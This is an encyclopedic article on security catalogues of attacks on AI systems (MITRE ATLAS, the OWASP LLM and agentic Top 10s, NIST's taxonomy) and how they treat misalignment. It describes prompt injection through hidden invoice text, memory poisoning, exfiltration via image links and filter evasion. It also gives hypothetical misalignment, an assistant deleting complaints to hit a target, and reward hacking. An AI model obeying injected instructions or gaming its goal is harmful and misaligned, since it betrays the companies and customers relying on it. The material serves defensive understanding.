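# Security catalogues of attacks on AI systems: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and their relation to taxonomies of misalignment

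## What attack catalogues are and how they reached AI

An attack catalogue is a published list or matrix of the ways one class of systems can fail or be attacked. Each entry has an identifier, and someone keeps the catalogue up to date. Computer security has used such catalogues since the late 1990s, and security organisations have built them for artificial intelligence since 2020. The best known are MITRE ATLAS, a matrix of attacker behaviour, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of weaknesses in products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both cover deployed products and mostly assume an attacker. AI safety researchers have written separate taxonomies for systems that pursue the wrong goals with no attacker present. How far the security catalogues cover these failures now matters in practice, because companies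 have begun to let language models act on their own.

Attack catalogues give security teams a shared vocabulary. SC Media notes that when teams name the same behaviour differently, they struggle to compare what they can detect or to share what they have found. In AI, according to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

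### One attack in the older catalogues

Suppose an online shop's program takes whatever a visitor types in the search box and pastes it into a database command written in the query language SQL. One visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name. Nothing in the finished command separates the shop's text from the visitor's, so the database runs all of it and returns the table of customers. This is called SQL injection, and it is among the most common attacks on the web. The older catalogues each record a different part of it.

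Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), started in 1999, gives every publicly disclosed flaw its own number. If thousands of stores run the same shop software, a flaw in its search box gets one record, identified by a year and a sequence number. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisations around the world assign the numbers, and each flaw that a vendor could fix independently generally gets its own record. A record holds a short description and some references, while other databases supply severity scores and repair instructions. The program has never sorted its records into a taxonomy. Its stated reason is that a classification that works for all vulnerabilities is still a research problem, and that counting flaws is different work from categorising them.

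The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a dictionary of types of mistake, used to sort vulnerabilities. SQL injection is CWE-89, whichever product contains it. A CWE entry describes the underlying flaw, while a CVE entry describes one instance of it in a product (Miessler, 2014, *The Difference Between CWE and CVE*), so one CWE entry can cover many CVE entries. Radical Notion's *CVE vs CWE* gives the example of CVE-2021-44228, the "Log4Shell" vulnerability in the logging library Log4j, which is an instance of CWE-502, the general error of rebuilding program objects from untrusted data.

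ATT&CK, which MITRE also maintains, describes the intruder's actions rather than the faulty code. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) divides these into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, a technique is a way of reaching that aim, and a procedure is the exact way in which a particular attacker has done it. The shop break-in would go under the tactic Initial Access, as a case of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. Copying the customer table would go under Collection, and sending it out of the company under Exfiltration. CVE has a single record for the vulnerability, while ATT&CK describes the attack as a series of steps under several tactics. Many of those steps would be the same if the intruder had got in another way.

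MITRE built the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 13, 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques under 15 tactics for company networks alone. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. ATT&CK includes it because intruders run it to learn where they are, but administrators also run it all the time, and an alarm at every use would overwhelm analysts. The fact that a technique is listed in ATT&CK is therefore only weak evidence that someone using it is an attacker.

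The OWASP Top 10 for web applications is deliberately the least detailed of these catalogues. It is an awareness document that ranks ten categories of risk for people who will not read a full dictionary of weaknesses. In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the shop's flaw falls under Injection, a category now ranked fifth that covers 38 CWE types. These include both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low in impact and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact, so the category's rank is a poor guide to how severe any single injection flaw is.

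OWASP's ranking method matters for what came later in AI. For the 2025 edition, companies and anonymous donors supplied test results on more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP counted the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness, ignoring how many instances each application had. It used these data to choose only eight of the ten categories. It chose the other two from a survey of practitioners, arguing that years may pass before anyone can test for a weakness at scale. That argument is reasonable, and it means the list has always combined measurement with professional opinion.

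### Who makes the lists, and who uses them

MITRE is an American non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the United States government. Its work on CVE depends on one sponsor, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that in April 2025 MITRE told reporters it would add no new CVE records after April 16, when its funding ran out. One of its vice presidents warned of harm to national vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. CISA then extended the contract, worth $57.8 million, by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later denied that funding had been the problem and blamed contract administration. In January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO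 story reproduced on longform.social. More recently, the program has had to deal with a surge in the number of records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes an effort to improve their quality and some scepticism among experts about the plan.

ATLAS has a broader base of contributors. Since 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has run a project in which member companies help extend it. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen contributing organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They include firms that sell AI, security firms and banks that are exposed to its risks.

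At OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, volunteers write the lists. OWASP is an international non-profit founded in 2001, and its community is open to anyone. Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* puts its membership in the tens of thousands. For the first LLM list, OWASP counted nearly 500 experts, of whom a little over 125 were active contributors. They came from AI and security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. Steve Wilson, then at the security firm Contrast Security, contributed the first version. Companies also pay to sponsor the wider project, and OWASP (2026) named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as its newest sponsors. Security vendors are useful participants because they see many attacks, but they also sell protection against the entries on the list. Both facts are relevant when a category moves up the list.

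The catalogues differ in their users as well as their entries. Software vendors and IT departments use CVE numbers to make sure they are fixing the same vulnerability. Defenders use ATT&CK to look for gaps in their monitoring, plan mock attacks and compare security products before buying. The Top 10 lists are for developers and the people who train them. AI companies also work with these frameworks. Davison (2026), in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to find out how well the security community's frameworks work when attackers use AI. That study dealt with AI as the attacker's tool, whereas ATLAS and the LLM list deal mainly with attacks on AI systems.

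### The basic terms

A few terms recur in arguments about these catalogues, and the same imaginary assistant will illustrate all of them. It is built on a language model, and it reads a company's email, sends replies and files documents.

A **threat model** is a statement of what is to be protected, from whom, and what that party can do. The assistant's threat model might be to protect the customer records from outsiders who can email the company but cannot log in. A **vulnerability** is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to cause harm. The assistant has one if it can send any file to any address without a person's approval.

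**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model act against its developer's intent, whether a user types it or somebody hides it in content that the model reads. For example, a stranger emails the company an invoice with a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the customer list, and the assistant complies. As in the shop's search box, instructions and data arrive in one stream, but the remedies differ. A programmer can secure the search box by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. For language models, OWASP's advice, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is to assume that something will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Prompt injection is at the top of OWASP's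 list, but it does not strictly need an attacker, because OWASP's definition also covers input from a legitimate user who means no harm.

The assistant is an **agent**, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. To settle a billing complaint, for example, it might look up the account, issue a refund and write to the customer. **Misalignment** means that a system pursues goals or behaviour its developers or users did not intend, without an attacker having caused it. An example would be if the assistant were told to bring the number of open complaints down to zero and deleted them. The threat model above does not cover this case because it names only outsiders. But the deletion still harms customers, and an attacker could also have used the assistant's permission to delete mail.

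That last example sits on the boundary usually drawn between security and safety. Safety covers harm from any cause, and security is the part of safety that deals with harm someone intends. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, explicitly adopts this usage. It describes AI security as the subset of AI safety that protects systems from malicious actions against their confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (keeping data and behaviour correct) or availability (keeping the service running).

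Not everyone uses the words this way. Many engineers use "safety" only for accidents, which makes the two fields separate rather than one part of the other. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as Kiribuchi and colleagues record. The meaning of "misaligned" varies too. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had an entry for "Misaligned Outputs". Kiribuchi and colleagues read it as describing the same attack as the entry for indirect prompt injection, seen from a different objective. The word there refers to something an attacker causes, which most alignment researchers would find odd, so matching catalogues by their vocabulary can mislead.

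### The AI catalogues since 2020

The first AI catalogues borrowed their form from the older ones. In October 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other partners published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The name refers to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. MITRE relaunched the work as ATLAS in June 2021, and according to MITRE's release note (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK. OWASP's 2023 LLM list likewise adopted the format of its web Top 10. NIST's series is more like a textbook with numbered headings, and its 2025 edition cites more than 400 works.

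AI agents are the reason for most of the recent releases. OWASP now keeps a separate Top 10 for them. According to *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), the LLM list is for securing the model layer and the agentic list is for securing the execution layer. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so any count of its entries soon goes out of date. ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents in its October 2026 version, according to a Japanese summary, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

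The newest catalogue is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft dated November 9, 2026. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on agents, and it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". NIST (2026) is taking comments until December 18.

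| Date | Catalogue | Publisher | Unit of entry | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | MITRE, Microsoft and partners | Attack technique, under a tactic | Security analysts |
| June 2021; monthly releases by May 2026 | ATLAS | MITRE | Attack technique, under a tactic | Defenders of AI systems |
| August 2023 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, first edition | OWASP | Ranked weakness | Developers, data scientists, security experts |
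| January 2024 | Adversarial Machine Learning, first edition | NIST | Class of attack | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI |
| November 2024 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | OWASP | Ranked weakness | Developers and security experts |
| March 2025 | Adversarial Machine Learning, 2025 edition | NIST | Class of attack, with an identifier | As for the first edition |
| December 2025 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Ranked risk | Builders and defenders of agents |
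| August 2026 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition | OWASP | Ranked weakness | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs |
| October 2026 | ATT&CK version 20, with new AI techniques | MITRE | Attack technique, under a tactic | Network defenders |
| November 2026 | Adversarial Machine Learning, 2026 draft | NIST | Class of attack, with a new index for agents | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern "SI" systems |

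## Deciding what to include: attacks, accidents and alignment

Harms that nobody intended are the difficult cases in deciding what a catalogue of AI security problems should include. A driverless car might run through a junction because an attacker tampered with the model that reads road signs, or because the wind knocked the stop sign down. The passengers are in the same danger either way, but a company would test for the two failures differently and probably give them to different teams. Compiling each of four AI catalogues meant deciding whether to list both.

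### Attacks and accidents side by side

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists both attacks and accidents. It counts more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning from the previous two years. The team, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, thought that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up, and wanted one vocabulary for all of them. Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) similarly says that inconsistent terms had limited the usefulness of the research.

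They define an intentional failure as one involving an active adversary who wants to make the system misclassify something, give up private training data or reveal its algorithm, and they list eleven such failures.

| Intentional failure | What the attacker does | Breaks normal access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | No |
| Poisoning attack | Contaminates the training process | No |
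| Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task its makers did not intend | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object, such as patterned glasses, that fools a recognition system | No |
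| Malicious provider recovering training data | Queries a customer's model to extract the customer's data | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Trains in a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | Yes |

Seven of the eleven break no access rule. In one of the paper's examples of model stealing, researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries within ten minutes. They queried it just as a customer would, so only their purpose made this an attack.

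An unintentional failure has no adversary. The system simply produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Kumar and colleagues listed six of these.

| Unintended failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system that learns from rewards exploits a gap between the reward its designers wrote and the one they meant |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal |
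| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when its environment differs from the one it trained in |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody has altered |
| Common corruption | Tilted, zoomed or noisy images defeat the system |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in the conditions it has to work in |

The footnotes trace much of this list to AI safety research. Side effects come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues reuse its example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The software is "formally correct" in the sense that it has no bug. Distributional shift comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which Jan Leike and colleagues trained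 two systems to reach a goal without touching lava. Both learned to do it but failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly. For reward hacking, Kumar and colleagues cite a public collection of systems that had gamed their objectives. The other three failures come from work on image recognition. One of them is the fallen stop sign, which Justin Gilmer and colleagues had used to argue that people who defend against clever attackers lose sight of realistic conditions.

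Kumar and colleagues classified attacks in more detail than unintended failures. For every attack, they recorded whether it compromised confidentiality, integrity or availability, and for most attacks, how much the attacker had to know. For all six unintended failures, the entry under "Compromises" is just "Safety of the system". The practical results they report also concern attacks. Microsoft gave its machine-learning engineers a threat model to work through before deployment and its incident responders a standard way to classify machine-learning vulnerabilities.

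The guidance for those threat models, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), came out in the same month. It is organised around the failure-modes paper, which it calls an "Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Taxonomy". The threats attached to its review questions are the eleven attacks. At least one of the questions, about how a team would notice wrong outputs that raise no error, would catch an accident equally well, but the robot and the vase are not among the threats. So the narrowing began almost at once, inside the company that had helped to write the broader list.

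### The interviews behind the Threat Matrix

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the paper's lead author, also led *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström et al., 2020), a study of how organisations protected their machine-learning systems. The researchers interviewed 28 organisations, 18 with more than a thousand employees and 10 smaller. In each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, the largest group, and none were startups, so if anything the sample leaned towards organisations with the most reason to be ready. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

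Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft's publicity used the better-known figure of 25 out of 28, which appears to count three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily as unprepared. The share is close to nine in ten either way. Five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were willing to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was more worried about targeted phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company.

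A sample of 28 is small, but *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports a similar finding from Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants. They found that awareness of security and privacy threats was low because practitioners put functionality first.

The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would hurt it most. Poisoning came first with ten choices and model stealing second with six. The choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The options came from the 2019 list of eleven attacks and did not include reward hacking or distributional shift, so the study cannot show whether practitioners worried more about attackers than about accidents. Kumar and colleagues state among the study's limitations that they considered only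 malicious attacks and did not investigate "broader safety failures" such as reward hacking.

Their remedy was to bring attacks on machine learning into the tools that security staff already used. Researchers would register each new attack they published in MITRE's ATT&CK, where analysts could see it beside traditional ones. Analysts would write their detection rules in a shareable format, so that one person's insight could protect many companies. Developers would log important events in their models and send the logs to the monitoring systems that security teams already watched. Vulnerabilities would get tracking numbers, as in CVE, although the authors admitted it was unclear how to score them.

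The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix carried out the first part of this plan. Microsoft and MITRE released it on October 22, 2020, with contributions from 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains the choice of audience: "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem." The matrix took the form of ATT&CK because security analysts already knew it, and they would not have to learn a new format for a subject they already thought futuristic. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites an October 2020 survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response.

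### A deliberate omission

In late September, the repository of the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) opened with a table of nine attacks, reworked from the 2019 list. Physical examples, malicious providers and backdoors no longer had their own rows, and the table had a new row for model replication (building a rougher copy of a model). It included none of the six unintended failures.

The evidence suggests that the matrix's makers left out safety failures on purpose. Kumar was the matrix's contact at Microsoft, and the interview study had already named the safety failures and excluded them. At the launch, Microsoft directed engineers and policymakers to the 2019 taxonomy and offered the matrix to security analysts, so the two documents had different readers. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the matrix as an effort to "codify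 the security failures in AI systems". The 2025 taxonomy again covers both safety and security failures.

MITRE also knew that the project had gaps. In an interview MITRE published about the project, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, observed that AI can cause disruption when it simply fails as well as when a malicious actor is involved. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's work on AI and autonomy, said there would be "plenty of big problems ahead that we aren't addressing with this initiative". They wanted to begin with what they called the fundamentals, and neither argued that accidents matter less.

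The rules for contributors then made it hard to include accidents. According to MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* page, a case study should describe an attack that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a production, commercial system. The 2019 paper defined integrity as only authorised parties being able to modify the system. By that definition, the robot that breaks the vase has not lost its integrity, because nobody has modified it.

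Where somebody did act against an owner's wishes, the editors were more generous. One of the earliest case studies concerns Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. An outside researcher registered as a new user of its misconfigured code repository and gained access to credentials, copies of its applications and the keys to 70,000 video samples. The entry itself notes that this involved no adversarial machine learning. In another, researchers used public documentation to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was releasing in stages because it considered the full version dangerous. It is hard to say which of the three security properties they breached. The matrix therefore had room for an intrusion with no machine-learning technique in it, and for a replication that many would call ordinary research, but not for a machine-learning failure without an adversary. (MITRE ATLAS, the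 matrix's successor, has grown a great deal since.)

Policy writers continued to discuss the failures in the other half of the 2019 list. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift and natural adversarial examples as failures that machine learning adds to the usual software faults, and refers readers to Kumar and colleagues for the attacks.

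### OWASP's seventh entry

A security catalogue included alignment for a few weeks in the spring of 2023. OWASP's first draft of a Top 10 for LLM applications, which Trend Micro (2023) dates to May, listed "Inadequate AI alignment" seventh. CSO Online reported the draft's contents at the time, and ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* also lists alignment seventh. The entry covered any model whose objectives and behaviour do not match its intended use. The causes it gave were poorly defined objectives, badly chosen reward functions or training data, and too little testing. Its example, which involves no attacker, was an assistant for system administrators that runs harmful commands or favours actions that degrade performance or security.

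The way the draft came about makes it doubtful that OWASP was taking a position on alignment here. Steve Wilson, who started the project, describes the process in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later book for O'Reilly. He collected research papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, gave it a few entries from OWASP's web list as examples, and asked it for a draft Top 10 in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web Top 10, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams encouraged him to continue.

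Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* adds that Wilson worked on version 0.1 alone, over one weekend. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's text reached the public draft. But a chatbot that had just summarised the literature on language models, and had the web list as its template, might well suggest alignment from the literature and access controls from the list, and both were in the draft. The seventh entry, on alignment, is therefore weak evidence of anyone's considered view.

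One of the most heated debates in the working group that took over was about what counts as a vulnerability. Wilson discussed it on The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, two weeks into the group's eight-week schedule, when it had 260 members. He said some entries in the draft depended on human factors more than security people were used to, and were "a lot more AI safety than AI security". Version 0.5 followed on July 1.

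| Place | First draft, May 2023 | Version 0.5, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injections | Prompt injections |
| 2 | Data leakage | Insecure output handling |
| 3 | Inadequate sandboxing | Training data poisoning |
| 4 | Unauthorised code execution | Denial of service |
| 5 | Server-side request forgery | Supply chain |
| 6 | Overreliance on LLM-generated content | Permission issues |
| 7 | Inadequate AI alignment | Data leakage |
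| 8 | Insufficient access controls | Excessive agency |
| 9 | Improper error handling | Overreliance |
| 10 | Training data poisoning | Insecure plugins |

Only four of the ten subjects kept an entry under a similar name, so the removal of alignment was part of a general rewrite. The introduction to OWASP's version 0.5 (2023) does not explain any of the removals, and Wilson did not mention alignment when he discussed the finished list with Infosecurity Magazine, so the reason has to be inferred by comparing the entries.

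The most likely explanation is that most of OWASP's readers could not apply the original remedy. To prevent inadequate alignment, the first draft told teams to align the model's reward functions and training data with the outcomes they wanted. But OWASP writes for people who build products on language models, and most of them rent the model from another company and cannot change its reward function. Excessive Agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, covers much of the same harm and has a remedy they can apply. Version 0.5 says that "LLMs should not self-police" and that the controls belong in the interfaces through which the model acts. Under this entry, the owner of the assistant for system administrators removes its permission to run harmful commands, instead of having to make sure that it would never try to run one. The owner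 does not need to know whether the cause would have been a bad objective, a mistake or a stranger's hidden instruction.

OWASP still covered more than attacks. Overreliance, which means trusting a model's output without checking it, needs no attacker and stayed on the list. In the introduction to version 0.5, the group states its purpose as finding the top "security and safety issues". Both entries stayed in the first published edition, for which contributors chose from more than 45 proposals. Infosecurity Magazine remarked that they can sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities. Wilson defended their inclusion by arguing that such threats become relevant because these models are built on human language. Version 0.5 also cites the 2019 failure-modes paper, though among the references for its supply-chain entry.

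In 2023, *New reference standard on LLM application security started*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged alignment researchers to take part in the OWASP project so that they could contribute their expertise and learn from security people how to make a standard. The forum has many readers in AI safety, but the post's author had found no mention of the project there or on the Alignment Forum, and the post drew no comments.

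### NIST's coordinates for an attack

NIST organized its taxonomy, AI 100-2, around attackers. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It lists three main classes of attack on predictive systems: evasion (changing an input so that the model gets it wrong), poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model) and privacy attacks (extracting information about the data or the model). The classes for generative systems are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks (the attacker types to the model) and indirect prompt injection (the attacker plants text for the model to read).

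NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the restrictions on what the model will produce. Capabilities include control over the training data, the model or documents that the model reads, and the ability to send queries. The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete ("white-box") to none ("black-box").

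The invoice with hidden white text is easy to place in NIST's scheme. It is an indirect prompt injection against a deployed generative system, by a stranger who controls one document, wants the customer list and knows nothing about the model's internals. If the same assistant deletes complaints because somebody told it to reduce their number to zero, the scheme has no place for the accident, because there is no attacker whose goal, capability and knowledge could be described. The 2025 edition does have a class called "Misaligned Outputs", but it covers misalignment that an attacker causes. An editor of the Threat Matrix, by contrast, could have added a column for accidents without changing the others.

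### For and against starting from an attacker

An attack gives testers something definite to try. Rodriguez argued that people who try to imagine every possible challenge and vulnerability will "never get anywhere", and that teams who rehearse attacks should work from real ones. The Threat Matrix included a good example, an attack on the email filter sold by Proofpoint. Two researchers noticed that the filter left scores in the headers of emails. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, used the copy to find out which messages would score well, and got malicious messages past the real filter. The flaw has a CVE number, and a defender can repeat each step of the attack to see whether it still works.

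Accidents can also be tested. In "AI Safety Gridworlds", Leike and colleagues trained agents in a simulated grid containing lava, then moved the lava and observed how the agents behaved. This is as clear an experiment as any mock attack, but it involved no production system and no victim.

Attacks are not reliably easier to fix, either. The first version of the Threat Matrix attributes them to "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms". Kumar, Nyström and colleagues did not know how to patch a vulnerable model and check that it still worked as well as before. Microsoft took its 2016 chatbot Tay offline after Twitter users coordinated to teach it abusive language. Wilson had hoped that the experts in his group would know how to prevent prompt injection, but they did not. He compared it to phishing, where training people helps but has never been enough.

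The better argument for limiting a catalogue to attacks is that companies assign different failures to different teams. Marshall and colleagues list membership inference among their threats but call it "a privacy issue, not a security issue", and leave the response to the privacy team. Companies that separate the two would not have known which team should handle an entry on reward hacking, and in 2020 only six of 28 would assign staff to attacks on machine learning. A catalogue that security analysts could use at once had a better chance of changing anything. But how companies divide their work is little guide to which failures do the most harm, and the division itself is disputable. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, the Software Engineering Institute's response to an earlier NIST taxonomy, argues that resilient machine learning takes good data science and software engineering as well as good cybersecurity.

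Older catalogues of computer failure did not separate attacks from accidents. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces Peter Neumann's 1994 catalogue, where wilful misuse is one entry among design flaws, broken hardware and acts of God. It also objects to the word "misuse", because the word implies intent and so leaves out failures that begin with an oversight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) returns to this approach. It starts from the ways a system can fail and then looks for causes, which include adversaries, poor data, changed software interfaces and unclear lines of responsibility. Clancy told his interviewer that the most dangerous adversaries of the American electric grid are squirrels. He meant that attacks through AI were not the most likely threat to infrastructure, but his example also shows that a catalogue of attackers' techniques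 would leave out damage caused by animals.

Classification is also difficult in practice because responders often see a failure before they know its cause. The Tay incident counts as a poisoning attack because the chatbot's users had a plan. If they had merely been unpleasant, the incident would have been classed under incomplete testing, even though the bot could have learned the same words and responders could not have told the two cases apart from its output.

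Excessive Agency avoids that difficulty because limits on permissions work whatever the cause, but they don't help when the job requires the dangerous permission. An assistant that handles a company's mail may well need to delete some of it. If it deletes complaints to reduce their number, an investigator will find no attacker and no surplus permission, and no other entry in version 0.5 fits.

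## Building an attack matrix: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE keeps all of ATLAS in one open data file, which supplies the website and its associated tools (MITRE, *ATLAS Data*). The July 2026 release (2026.07) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, which are recommended defences (MITRE, 2026). The file also includes case studies of particular attacks, which serve as evidence for the techniques.

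Published descriptions of ATLAS give other totals. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, lists 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. A reference page called *MITRE ATLAS* gives the same number for version 5.4.0, from February 2026. MITRE created six techniques between late December and the end of January, so 84 is unlikely to be right for both versions. A page from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, gives 84 as the current number. The training company EC-Council lists 57 case studies and 170 techniques, a total that makes sense only if it includes sub-techniques. It also lists 35 mitigations, which matches the file before July, when MITRE added two.

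ATLAS has grown much faster since AI agents became common. It had 47 techniques and sub-techniques at its launch in June 2021, 112 by September 2025 and 178 ten months later. It therefore gained about as many in those ten months as in the previous four years. MITRE's ATT&CK matrix for company networks is still about four times as large.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
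|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 57 (a count from before July) |

The tactics in ATLAS have changed, though their number has stayed nearly the same. MITRE added the sixteenth, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. Its description singles out AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

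### The sixteen tactics

The table lists the tactics in the rough order of an attack, with a technique for each. An attacker may skip some stages and return to others.

| Tactic | The attacker wants to | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Email a company's service addresses to see whether an AI agent answers |
| Resource Development | Get the means for an attack | Register a software package under a name that chatbots tend to make up |
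| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | Put hidden instructions on a web page that an agent will read |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model itself | Query it through the same interface as a paying customer |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Persuade somebody to load a model file that has code hidden in it |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Plant an instruction in a chatbot's long-term memory |
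| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Use an agent's tools, which may reach further than the user can |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Damage a malicious model file so that scanners cannot open it |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Ask a company's assistant for passwords left in internal documents |
| Discovery | Learn how the system is set up | Ask an agent which tools it has |
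| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | Log in to another AI service with a stolen access token |
| Collection | Gather material worth stealing | Copy models and datasets |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model | Train a copy of the model and practise on it |
| Command and Control | Direct systems already compromised | Pass orders to malware through a public chatbot's web page |
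| Exfiltration | Get the data out | Make a chatbot display an image whose web address contains the stolen text |
| Impact | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy | Run up the victim's bill for AI services |

Fourteen of these tactics have a reference number that links them to their counterparts in ATT&CK. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have none, because they cover work that an ordinary network intruder doesn't have to do. To get past a spam filter, for example, an attacker must find a way to see how the filter responds and then prepare a message that it will misclassify. MITRE notes that this preparation is difficult to prevent because attackers can do much of it on their own computers.

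The tactics borrowed from ATT&CK don't always fit attacks on AI systems. MITRE describes Execution as an attempt to run malicious code, but a model that obeys a hidden instruction may run no code at all. In July 2026 MITRE widened one technique, User Execution, so that its effects include "malicious AI behavior" as well as code running on a machine. ATLAS and ATT&CK also change at different times. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into new tactics, but three months later ATLAS still had the old one.

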